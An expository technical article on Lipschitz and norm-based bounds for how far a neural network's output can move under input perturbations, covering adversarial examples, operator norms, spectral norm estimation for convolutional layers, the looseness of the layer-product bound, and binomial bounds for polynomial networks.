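# Norm-based bounds on how far a network's output can move when its input is perturbed

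## Norms, perturbations and Lipschitz constants

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. Adding a small vector δ, called the perturbation, to the input changes the output from f(x) to f(x + δ). A norm-based bound uses the sizes of the network's weights to give an upper limit on how far the output can move for any δ up to a chosen size ε.

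Much of the interest in such bounds goes back to a discovery about image classifiers that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make it return a different class of their choosing while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to find approximate solutions. They found a misclassified near-copy for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the copies were hard to tell from the originals by eye. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture in one set as an ostrich. The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

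Their results on handwritten digits show how unusual these perturbations are. Each digit has 784 pixels with intensities between 0 and 1. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues found the same weakness independently while working on computer security, and described it in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented in 2013). Their attacker wants a malicious PDF to pass as harmless, and may move the file's features no more than a maximum distance from their starting point. Changing the features along the slope of the classifier's score, within that distance, was enough to evade the detectors. They left the measure of distance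 open because it should reflect how hard a change is for the attacker to make. For spam, it might be the number of altered words.

Szegedy and colleagues also offered a first explanation. They treated the network as a chain of operators, one for each layer. Each operator can stretch a disturbance, and the norm of its weights limits how much.

### Vector norms and their duals

A norm gives a vector a size. The size is zero only for the zero vector, it scales with the vector, and it obeys the triangle inequality ‖x + y‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖y‖. Three norms matter most here:

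- ‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, the sum of the absolute entries
- ‖x‖₂ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), the Euclidean length
- ‖x‖∞ = the largest absolute entry

All three belong to the family of p-norms, (|x₁|^p + … + |xₙ|^p)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit for large p.

The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of a 784-pixel digit gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. Changing a single pixel by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5 in all three. So an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows the first perturbation and forbids the second, while an ℓ2 limit of 1 does the opposite. *What Is a Vector Norm?* (Higham, 2021) lists inequalities for converting between norms, such as ‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √n ‖x‖∞. For an image with thousands of pixels, the factor √n can make the converted bound much looser.

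Now take the simplest possible classifier score, a weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation changes it by w·δ. The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has norm 1. For the p-norms, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and this gives Hölder's inequality:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. For every w, some δ makes the inequality an equality, so for a linear score the bound is the exact worst case.

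*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers an ℓ∞ limit, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. A linear classifier's score rises most when every pixel with a positive weight increases by ε and every pixel with a negative weight decreases by ε. Reversing these changes lowers the score most. In either case the score changes by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εan if the n weights have average magnitude a. This grows with n, so many pixel changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. In the paper's experiment, this perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised the error of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

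### Operator norms

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix, so the next step is to measure matrices by what they do to vectors. The operator norm of A is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector:

‖A‖ = max over x ≠ 0 of ‖Ax‖ / ‖x‖

Therefore ‖Ax‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖x‖ for every x. *What Is a Matrix Norm?* (Higham, 2021) gives explicit formulas for the three common cases. The table shows their values for the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

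| Norm on input and output | Formula for ‖A‖ | Value here | Where A attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest column sum of absolute entries | 2 | (1, 0) goes to (1, 1) |
| ℓ2 | largest singular value | √2 | every nonzero vector |
| ℓ∞ | largest row sum of absolute entries | 2 | (1, 1) goes to (2, 0) |

The ℓ2 operator norm is called the spectral norm, and it equals the largest singular value. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, which is twice the identity matrix, so both are √2. A direct calculation gives the same result, since A sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), and the squares of these entries add up to 2(x₁² + x₂²). Unlike most matrices, A stretches every vector's Euclidean length by the same factor.

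Row and column sums are easier to compute than singular values, and they give an upper bound on the spectral norm: ‖A‖₂ ≤ √(‖A‖₁‖A‖∞). The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is another upper bound. In the example, both equal 2, while the spectral norm is 1.41. Using such upper bounds in place of the spectral norm keeps a bound on the output change valid but makes it looser.

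The input and output may also have different norms. With ℓ1 on the input and ℓ∞ on the output, the operator norm is the largest absolute entry, which is 1 in the example. With ℓ∞ on the input and ℓ1 on the output, computing the operator norm is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large matrices. For a linear score, the matrix is the single row w, and its operator norm is the dual norm of w.

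Applying the definition twice to a product AB gives ‖ABx‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖Bx‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ‖x‖, so ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖.

### Lipschitz constants

Networks are not linear, so they need a version of the operator norm that works for any function. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for all pairs of inputs x and y. For a layer Wx + b the bias b cancels in the subtraction, and L is simply ‖W‖.

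Some functions, such as f(x) = x² on the real line, have no Lipschitz constant. Since |x² − y²| = |x + y| |x − y|, the stretching factor is |x + y|, which has no upper limit. If x and y must both stay between −R and R, the factor never exceeds 2R, so f has a Lipschitz constant of 2R on that interval. This constant is local, meaning that the inequality need hold only on a stated region. Every polynomial of degree two or more has a local constant on each bounded interval but none on the whole real line. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), the attention layers of language models likewise have a finite constant on every ball of inputs but none overall.

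Derivatives give a way to find the constant. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, with one row for each output and one column for each input, and it describes how f responds to very small perturbations. To get from x to x + δ, move along the straight line between them and add up the small responses:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ) δ dt

The right-hand side has norm at most ‖δ‖ times the largest ‖J‖ on the line. Conversely, a small enough step from the point where ‖J‖ is largest, in the direction J stretches most, moves the output by as close to ‖J‖ times the step's length as one likes. So on a convex region the Lipschitz constant equals the largest operator norm of the Jacobian (strictly, the supremum). Convexity matters because the line between two points of the region must stay inside it, as Luo and colleagues note. For a single output, the Jacobian is the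 gradient and its operator norm is the gradient's dual norm.

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero and no derivative there. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extended the result to such functions, for any pair of norms. At a kink, they replace the Jacobian with the set containing the limits of Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. The norm of a weighted average is never larger than the largest norm among the matrices averaged, so, as *LipBaB* (2021) points out, a search for the maximum can skip the kinks.

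Automatic differentiation can return the wrong slope when the input to a ReLU is zero. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch, a common machine learning library, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0 and so returns 2 at x = 0. A Lipschitz constant estimated from that slope would be twice the true value. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that almost every choice of weights avoids the problem.

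The Jacobian at x is enough for a linear score, whose slope is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to explain their adversarial examples, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this assumption. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and an adversarial image seems to lie many pieces away from the original. Whatever explains adversarial examples, a guarantee has to cover the slopes of all the pieces within reach of the perturbation.

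With these definitions the 2013 explanation takes one line. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so for a layer with weights W and bias b,

‖max(0, W(x + δ) + b) − max(0, Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖Wδ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖δ‖

Each layer stretches a disturbance by at most ‖W‖, the spectral norm of its weights, so the product of these norms limits how much the whole network can stretch it. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the norms for the eight weight layers of AlexNet and got values from 2.75, in the first layer, to 11, in the fifth. Even the first layer might therefore nearly triple a disturbance. They noted that these values are upper limits, so large ones do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small enough ones would rule them out.

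### Margins, robustness and proof

A classifier returns the class with the highest score. The scores can have a Lipschitz constant, but the returned class cannot, because it jumps when the input crosses from one class to another. The margin m is the winning class's score minus the best competing score. The class stays the same as long as the original winner's score remains above every other score. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the margin is 2, so the class cannot change if every score moves by less than 1. A bound on how far a perturbation can move the scores therefore gives a certified radius, a size below which no perturbation can change the class.

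A large margin means little without a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 makes both its margins and its Lipschitz constant 100 times larger, but leaves its answers and adversarial examples unchanged. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between a standard network and one built to have a small Lipschitz constant. The standard network may start with a much larger margin but lose it over a far shorter distance.

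Discussions of robustness often conflate three claims about a model: that it resists known attacks, that it is robust, and that someone has proved it robust. Brau and colleagues define a model as robust at an input x if no perturbation δ of norm at most ε changes the class. An attack searches for such a perturbation. Finding one shows that the model is not robust at x, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too weak. Brau and colleagues describe a long run of defences that withstood known attacks until somebody improved the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples and cut its error under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, which is real progress against that attack but no guarantee against any other.

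A network may also resist every perturbation of size ε even though nobody has a workable way to prove it. Linear classifiers, by contrast, are easy to certify but may not be robust. Hölder's inequality gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, so a proof takes almost no computation. That distance may be tiny, though, and the linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s failed on nearly every image at ε = 0.25.

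A certificate shows that the answer is stable, not that it is right. A model that is confidently wrong at x may be provably wrong everywhere nearby. For example, a classifier that returns "3" for every image has a perfect certificate at every input and for every ε.

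## Multiplying layer norms through the depth of a network

Luo and colleagues note that the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard to compute in general. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers gives an upper bound, called the product bound, which requires only one number per layer.

### Deriving the bound

A feed-forward network passes its input through N layers in turn. Starting from x₀ = x, layer ℓ computes

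x_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ x_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ)

where W_ℓ is a matrix of weights, b_ℓ is a vector of biases, and σ is an activation function, such as ReLU, that acts on each entry separately. The last vector, x_N, is the output f(x).

Now run the same network on x + δ and write x′_ℓ for the output of layer ℓ. The distance between the two runs after layer ℓ is

‖x′_ℓ − x_ℓ‖ = ‖σ(W_ℓ x′_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ) − σ(W_ℓ x_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ)‖

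≤ ‖(W_ℓ x′_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ) − (W_ℓ x_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ)‖

= ‖W_ℓ (x′_{ℓ−1} − x_{ℓ−1})‖

≤ ‖W_ℓ‖ ‖x′_{ℓ−1} − x_{ℓ−1}‖

The second line holds because ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is 1, so no entry of the difference grows and neither does its norm. In the third line the biases cancel, and the fourth uses the operator norm. Before the first layer the distance is ‖δ‖, and applying the argument N times gives

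‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_N‖ ⋯ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖δ‖

The argument works in any of the usual norms, and a layer's input and output can be measured in different norms, provided that each layer's input norm is the previous layer's output norm. For example, if the last matrix is measured from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, its operator norm is the Euclidean length of its longest row, and the bound limits how far each individual score can move.

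An activation with a Lipschitz constant other than 1 multiplies the bound by that constant at every layer where it occurs. The constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid, according to Luo and colleagues, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

Many modern networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + φ(x). By the triangle inequality, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the constant of φ. Luo and colleagues extend this bound to any network without loops by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products. With n skip-connected blocks in a row, each with a φ of constant c, there are 2ⁿ paths and the sum is (1 + c)ⁿ. The extra 1 can be unnecessary. If φ(x) = −x, the block always returns zero, so its constant is 0, but the bound is 2.

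Szegedy and colleagues calculated norms of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its fully connected layers. None is larger than 11, but their product is about 790,000. The resulting bound guarantees that the output moves by less than 1 only if the perturbation is shorter than about a millionth.

Even that figure leaves out the factors from AlexNet's normalisation and max-pooling layers. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of pixels. Szegedy and colleagues treat it as 1-Lipschitz, which is correct when the windows do not overlap. In AlexNet they do, and one pixel can be the largest in four windows. A change in that pixel then appears in four outputs, which doubles its Euclidean length. The three pooling layers could add a factor of up to 8.

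### Computing the norm of a matrix

Computing the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm involves adding up absolute values in columns or rows. The spectral norm takes more work. A full singular value decomposition gives it directly, but the running time grows with the cube of the matrix's width, which is a problem when computing the norm of every layer at every training step.

The usual alternative is power iteration, which starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, so ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm. It does so from below, because the spectral norm is by definition the largest value of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors of length 1. Convergence depends on the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest, and is slow when the two are close.

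Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from the other side. They replace W by WᵀW, then replace that matrix by its own transpose times itself, and so on. Every such step squares all the singular values, so the largest soon dwarfs the others. They then take the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and undo the squaring with a root. After s steps the result is

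(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(s+1)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. The sum contains σ₁^p and no negative terms, so the result can never fall below σ₁. Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large or too small for a computer to store, so the algorithm rescales the matrix at each step and puts the scale back at the end.

The difference is easy to see on a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, which has spectral norm 1. Power iteration starts from the direction (1, 1).

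| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.00002 |

Delattre and colleagues found the same pattern on 100 random matrices of size 2000 × 1000. Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps every time. Power iteration typically needed more than 2,000 steps, and in some runs up to 5,000, and in their comparison it gave an estimate that was too low at every step. Each Gram step takes more computation, since it multiplies whole matrices, whereas power iteration multiplies a matrix by a vector.

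The paper proves that Gram iteration converges almost quadratically, so each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. The theorem is stated without exceptions, but this speed depends on one singular value being larger than the rest. In a 100 × 100 orthogonal matrix all the singular values are 1, and the formula gives 100^(1/p), which is 10 at the start and still 1.07 after five steps. Power iteration gives the exact answer immediately, because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector. This case matters in practice because many networks designed for certification have orthogonal weights. Gram iteration still gives a valid upper bound for these matrices, but a looser one.

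For a guarantee, the direction of an error in a norm estimate matters more than its size. Overestimating a norm makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, while underestimating it makes the radius larger than the proof supports. Small errors also compound when the norms are multiplied. If the estimates for 50 layers are each 1% too low, their product is 39% too low. The network's true Lipschitz constant may still be below this product, because the product bound usually has slack, but the calculation doesn't prove that it is. Even an iteration that converges from above gives a strict guarantee only if rounding does not push the result below the true norm.

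### Convolutional layers

Most layers in an image classifier are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Images have several channels, such as red, green and blue, and each output channel has its own weights for every input channel.

A convolution is linear, so a matrix can represent it, but that matrix is enormous. For a 56 × 56 image with 64 channels in and out, it has about 200,000 rows and as many columns, or 40 billion entries, while a 3 × 3 kernel has fewer than 37,000 weights.

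The Fourier transform gives a way around this. Suppose that the image wraps around at its edges, so that a kernel reaching past the right side picks up pixels from the left. Engineers call this circular padding. Feed in a wave that repeats across the image, and the output is a wave of the same frequency. Only its strength in each channel changes. For an n × n image, the weights at each frequency (u, v) therefore form a small matrix with one row for each output channel and one column for each input channel:

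D(u, v) = Σ K(p, q) e^(−2πi(pu + qv)/n)

Here K(p, q) is the matrix of weights at position (p, q) of the kernel, and the sum runs over all positions. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so the layer cannot stretch a combination of them by a larger factor than the most it stretches any single frequency. The spectral norm of the layer is therefore the largest spectral norm among the n² matrices D(u, v). In the example above, 3,136 matrices of size 64 × 64 replace one with 40 billion entries.

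Szegedy and colleagues already had a version of this formula that also covers convolutions that skip pixels. A layer with stride 4, like AlexNet's first, evaluates the kernel only at every fourth pixel in each direction. Sixteen input frequencies then produce the same output frequency, so the small matrix has columns for all of them. For AlexNet's first layer, which has 3 input channels and 96 output channels, this matrix has 96 rows and 48 columns. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) later made the Fourier method a standard tool for computing all the singular values of a layer with circular padding, not only the largest. *Fantastic Four* (2019) states that the layer's singular values are those of the n² small matrices put together.

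Most real networks surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so the formula is no longer exact. It can underestimate the spectral norm, in which case a bound computed from it may not hold. For a one-dimensional image of three pixels and the kernel (−1, 2, −1), the spectral norm is 3 with circular padding but 2 + √2, or about 3.41, with zero padding. The kernel stretches rapidly alternating patterns most, and three pixels in a circle cannot alternate perfectly because two neighbours always have the same sign.

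The remedy is to take the maximum over all frequencies, including those that do not fit the image a whole number of times. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proves that this maximum is an upper bound for zero padding. The bound holds because a zero-padded convolution is the same as extending the image with zeros to an infinite grid, convolving, and cropping the result. Cropping never makes a vector longer. For the kernel above, the maximum is 4, which is greater than 3.41.

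A computer can check only finitely many frequencies, so Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, derive a correction factor to cover the gaps between them. The factor approaches 1 as the image grows relative to the kernel. They also run Gram iteration without the Fourier transform by convolving the kernel with itself, which has the same effect as multiplying the layer's full matrix by its transpose. They tested their methods on layers small enough for the full matrix to fit in memory, with at most 32 channels on a 32 × 32 image. In these tests, power iteration remained below the true norm even after 100 steps.

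None of this is necessary for the ℓ∞ norm. Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022) proved in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant Improves Polynomial Nets* that the ℓ∞ operator norm of a zero-padded convolution equals that of its kernel reshaped into a matrix, with all the weights of each output channel in one row. This norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The two norms are equal because each row of the full convolution matrix contains weights from a single output channel. Rows for pixels near the edge lack some of those weights, but rows for positions where the whole kernel fits inside the image contain them all. The theorem assumes a kernel of odd width, no larger than the image.

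The same shortcut fails for the spectral norm. The kernel (1, 2, 1), written as a row, has a spectral norm of √6, or about 2.45, while the norm of the convolution approaches 4 on a long signal. Multiplying the kernel's norm by the square root of the number of kernel positions fixes this, giving 4.24 here. *Fantastic Four* applies the idea to two-dimensional kernels by reshaping the kernel in four ways and keeping the smallest result. In theory this is a true upper bound, but in practice people compute the four norms by power iteration, which removes the guarantee. For one layer of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, Delattre and colleagues got a "bound" of 2.03 this way, when the norm was at least 2.05.

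They also measured how errors in single layers build up over a whole network, by comparing each method's product of layer norms with the product from 100 steps of power iteration per layer. With Gram iteration the product was 1.14 times this reference for VGG16, which has 16 weight layers, and 1.92 times for ResNet152, which has 152. With the *Fantastic Four* bound the ratios were about 24 and 84,000. A faster formula by Araujo and colleagues, which is a true upper bound for each layer, gave ratios of about 5 billion for VGG16 and 10⁹⁶ for ResNet152. The last figure corresponds to a factor of only about 4 per layer. On ResNet152, Gram iteration took 0.26 seconds, against 725 seconds for the exact Fourier method with full singular value decompositions.

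### How the product overshoots

Perfect norms for every layer would still not make the product exact. For every number x,

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

A two-layer ReLU network can compute the identity function on the real numbers. The first matrix sends x to the pair (x, −x), ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, and the second matrix subtracts the second entry from the first. Both matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.

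The excess comes from combining two worst cases that never occur together. The first matrix stretches by √2 because it outputs two copies of the input, but ReLU then sets one of them to zero. The second matrix stretches by √2 only when its two inputs move in opposite directions, and here only one of them moves at a time, except when x crosses zero. Switching to ℓ∞ or ℓ1 does not lower the bound, because the two matrices have norms 1 and 2 in ℓ∞ and 2 and 1 in ℓ1, so the product is still 2.

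A network of n such blocks in a row still returns its input unchanged, but its product bound is 2ⁿ, which exceeds a million with 20 blocks. Consecutive blocks have no activation between them, so their neighbouring matrices can be merged, but the bound remains 2ⁿ.

The bound can be loose even without activations. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer divides the first coordinate by 10, together they do nothing. Their norms are 10 and 1, so the bound is 10, while the true value is 1. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that when a chain of square matrices multiplies to the identity, the bound equals the true value of 1 only if every matrix has a condition number of 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. For the last matrix, W_N, this is because the others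 must multiply to its inverse, so the bound is at least ‖W_N‖ ‖W_N⁻¹‖, the condition number of W_N.

Kuang and colleagues call the product the "trivial bound" and quote seven earlier works that dismiss it as loose or conservative. They cite measured gaps ranging from a factor of about 100 to more than 10²⁰. A chain of 67 identity blocks is enough to produce the larger gap.

### Dead neurons and biases

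Some of the examples in Kuang and colleagues' paper are more extreme, because the true constant is zero. Take two neurons in a row:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

The product bound is 1000 × 1000, or a million. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive, and z is 0 for every x. The second neuron is dead, meaning its output does not depend on the network's input.

In this case the signs show which neuron is dead, but in general whether a neuron is dead depends on which values the earlier layers can produce. Kuang and colleagues construct a neuron whose slope has magnitude one million while the preceding neuron's value is inside a certain window, and is zero otherwise. If that value never enters the window, the large weight has no effect. Checking whether it does requires working out the possible outputs of all the earlier layers, which can't be determined from the weight norms.

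Biases also affect a network's sensitivity, because they determine where each neuron is steep and where it is flat. They cancel in the third line of the derivation, but this is valid only because the line before it assumes the steepest slope for every neuron.

Kuang and colleagues ask how much of a network one can take before this begins to matter. They break the network into three kinds of operation: multiplying by a matrix, adding a bias and applying the activation. For three short sequences the product bound is exact in the Euclidean norm:

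- matrix, then bias, then activation
- activation, then matrix, then bias
- bias, then activation, then matrix

The proof uses an input at which every neuron is at its steepest. For ReLU, this is any input that makes all the neurons positive, because the activation then passes small changes on unaltered and the matrix can stretch them by its full norm. In the first sequence, the theorem needs a square matrix and excludes special cases because such an input doesn't always exist. For example, the first layer of the identity block sends a number x to two neurons as x and −x, which are never both positive, so its true constant is 1, below its bound of √2.

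None of these sequences is flexible enough to approximate every continuous function. That takes a second matrix: matrix, bias, activation, matrix. With this one addition the bound can be wrong by any factor. Kuang and colleagues prove it with a network that has one input, one output and an even number d of hidden ReLU neurons. Every input weight is 1, and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1:

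f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + …

Both weight vectors have Euclidean length √d, so the product bound is d, whatever the biases are. If all the biases equal 1, the neurons cancel in pairs, so f is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, then for x between −1 and 1 the neurons with output weight −1 are on and the others are off, so the slope is −d/2. The weights are the same in both networks, so a bound that uses only the weights gives the same value for both.

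The paper has similar constructions for tanh and for the sine function. The table gives the values for 100 hidden neurons.

| Activation | Product bound | True constant, first choice of biases | True constant, second choice of biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100 | 0 (all equal) | 50 (alternating 1 and −1) |
| tanh | 100 | 0 (all equal) | at least 29 (alternating 0 and 1) |
| sine | 100 | 100 (all zero) | 0 (alternating 0 and π) |

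With sine neurons, the output's actual movement can range from zero to the full product bound. When all the biases are zero, the 100 waves rise together and the bound is exact. If every second wave is shifted by half a period, the waves cancel completely. Kuang and colleagues compare this to constructive and destructive interference.

These examples also limit what any method based on weights alone can achieve. Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds than the product by using the fact that ReLU and tanh never decrease. But the standard versions ignore the biases, so their bounds must hold for every choice of biases. For the ReLU network above, no such method can prove a constant below 50, even when the biases make the function zero.

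The constructions show how loose the product bound can be, but its looseness varies widely among trained networks. For a small ReLU network with three weight layers, trained on handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues got a product bound of 26.78. A semidefinite method gave a bound of 17.88 for the same network, and rescaling the neurons between layers reduced the product to 21.94 without changing the function. They argue that the looseness comes partly from how people train networks, and that the gap shrinks when training penalises the product.

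## The binomial bound on a polynomial's change

The product bound does not cover polynomial networks, whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs, because layers that square or multiply their inputs have no Lipschitz constant on the whole input space. These networks are useful in practice, for example on encrypted data. Zhu and colleagues point out that protocols for computing on such data support only addition and multiplication, which are the only operations a polynomial network needs. A bound for these networks has to depend on the norm r of the input as well as the perturbation limit ε, because the same perturbation can change the output much more when the input is large.

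### Coefficient tensors

Take the polynomial 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂. It comes from a function of two vectors,

T₂(u, v) = 3u₁v₁ + 2u₁v₂ + 2u₂v₁

when both u and v are equal to x. This function is linear in u and linear in v, and the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 0) holds its coefficients. Higher degrees work the same way. The coefficient tensor T_k is an array of weights that takes k vectors, is linear in each of them, and gives the degree-k part of the output when all k vectors are x. A polynomial map of degree K is then

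f(x) = T₀ + T₁(x) + T₂(x, x) + … + T_K(x, …, x)

where T₀ is a constant and T₁ is an ordinary matrix.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, put a network with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation into this form. If the activation is the power tᵖ and there are no biases, the output is a sum of terms a(w·x)ᵖ, one for each hidden neuron, and each term contributes a(w·u₁)(w·u₂)⋯(w·u_p) to the tensor. Adding a bias only creates terms of lower degree, as in (w·x + b)² = (w·x)² + 2b(w·x) + b². Conversely, they prove that for d inputs, 2ᵖdᵖ⁻¹ hidden neurons are enough to reproduce the polynomial of any tensor of degree p.

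Several tensors can give the same polynomial. The function u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ is zero whenever u = v, so adding it to T₂ changes the tensor but not the network. To remove this ambiguity, we take T_k to be symmetric, meaning that its value does not depend on the order of its k vectors. *Non-symmetric polarization* (2016) restates the known result that each polynomial whose terms all have degree k has exactly one symmetric tensor. Averaging any other tensor for that polynomial over all orderings of the vectors gives the symmetric one, and averaging cannot increase the tensor's norm.

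### Expanding by order

Now add a perturbation. In degree 2, linearity gives

T₂(x + δ, x + δ) = T₂(x, x) + 2T₂(x, δ) + T₂(δ, δ)

The 2 appears because T₂(x, δ) and T₂(δ, x) are equal. In degree k, each of the k places holds either x or δ after multiplying out, which makes 2ᵏ terms. The order j of a term is the number of places that hold δ. There are C(k,j) = k!/(j!(k−j)!) ways to choose those places, and by symmetry all the terms of order j are equal. Therefore

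T_k(x + δ, …, x + δ) = Σ C(k,j) T_k(x, …, x, δ, …, δ)

where j runs from 0 to k and the j-th term contains k − j copies of x and j copies of δ.

The norm of a coefficient tensor extends the operator norm of a matrix. It is the largest output that T_k can produce from k vectors of norm 1, which may all be different:

‖T_k‖ = max ‖T_k(u₁, …, u_k)‖ over all u₁, …, u_k of norm 1

By linearity, a term of order j has norm at most ‖T_k‖rᵏ⁻ʲεʲ. The term of order 0 is the unperturbed output, which the subtraction removes. Adding up the others with the binomial theorem gives

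‖T_k(x + δ, …, x + δ) − T_k(x, …, x)‖ ≤ ‖T_k‖((r + ε)ᵏ − rᵏ)

and adding up the degrees gives the binomial bound for the whole network:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ Σ ‖T_k‖((r + ε)ᵏ − rᵏ), for k = 1, …, K

The constant T₀ cancels, as biases do in the product bound. The degree-1 term is ‖T₁‖ε, the usual bound for a linear map. The derivation works in any norm, provided r, ε and ‖T_k‖ all use the same input norm.

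The bound can also be written as p(r + ε) − p(r), where the one-variable polynomial p(t) = Σ‖T_k‖tᵏ replaces the network. It depends on the network only through the K norms ‖T_1‖, …, ‖T_K‖.

Shrinking the inputs does not improve the bound. The degree-k term equals ‖T_k‖rᵏ((1 + ε/r)ᵏ − 1), which depends on the perturbation only through its size relative to the input. Dividing every input by 10 means the tensor T_k must be 10ᵏ times larger to give the same outputs, so ‖T_k‖rᵏ stays the same.

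With r = 1, ε = 0.1 and ‖T_k‖ = 1, the four orders of a degree-4 term contribute 0.4, 0.06, 0.004 and 0.0001, for a total of 0.4641. For degree 10, the first three orders contribute 1.0, 0.45 and 0.12, and all ten orders total 1.594. The ratio of order 2 to order 1 is (k − 1)ε/(2r), so the higher orders matter more as the degree rises. For degree 100, order 1 contributes only 10 of a total of about 13,780, and order 9 contributes the most, about 1,902.

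### When the bound is exact

A tensor of rank one has the form c(w·u₁)(w·u₂)⋯(w·u_k) for a vector w, which we can take to have Euclidean length 1. Its polynomial is c(w·x)ᵏ and its norm is |c|. If x = rw and δ = εw, the output changes by c((r + ε)ᵏ − rᵏ), so the bound holds with equality.

To reach the bound, x and δ must both lie along w and point in the same direction. With k = 4, r = 1, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the bound is 0.4641. Reversing δ gives a change of 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439. If x is perpendicular to w and δ still lies along it, only the fourth-order term is nonzero, and the output changes by 0.0001.

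For Euclidean length, every symmetric tensor with a single output attains the bound, not only those of rank one. Stefan Banach proved that for any such tensor T_k there is a unit vector w with |T_k(w, …, w)| = ‖T_k‖. Taking x = rw and δ = εw again gives equality. So for one score and one degree, no smaller bound that depends only on ‖T_k‖, r and ε can be valid.

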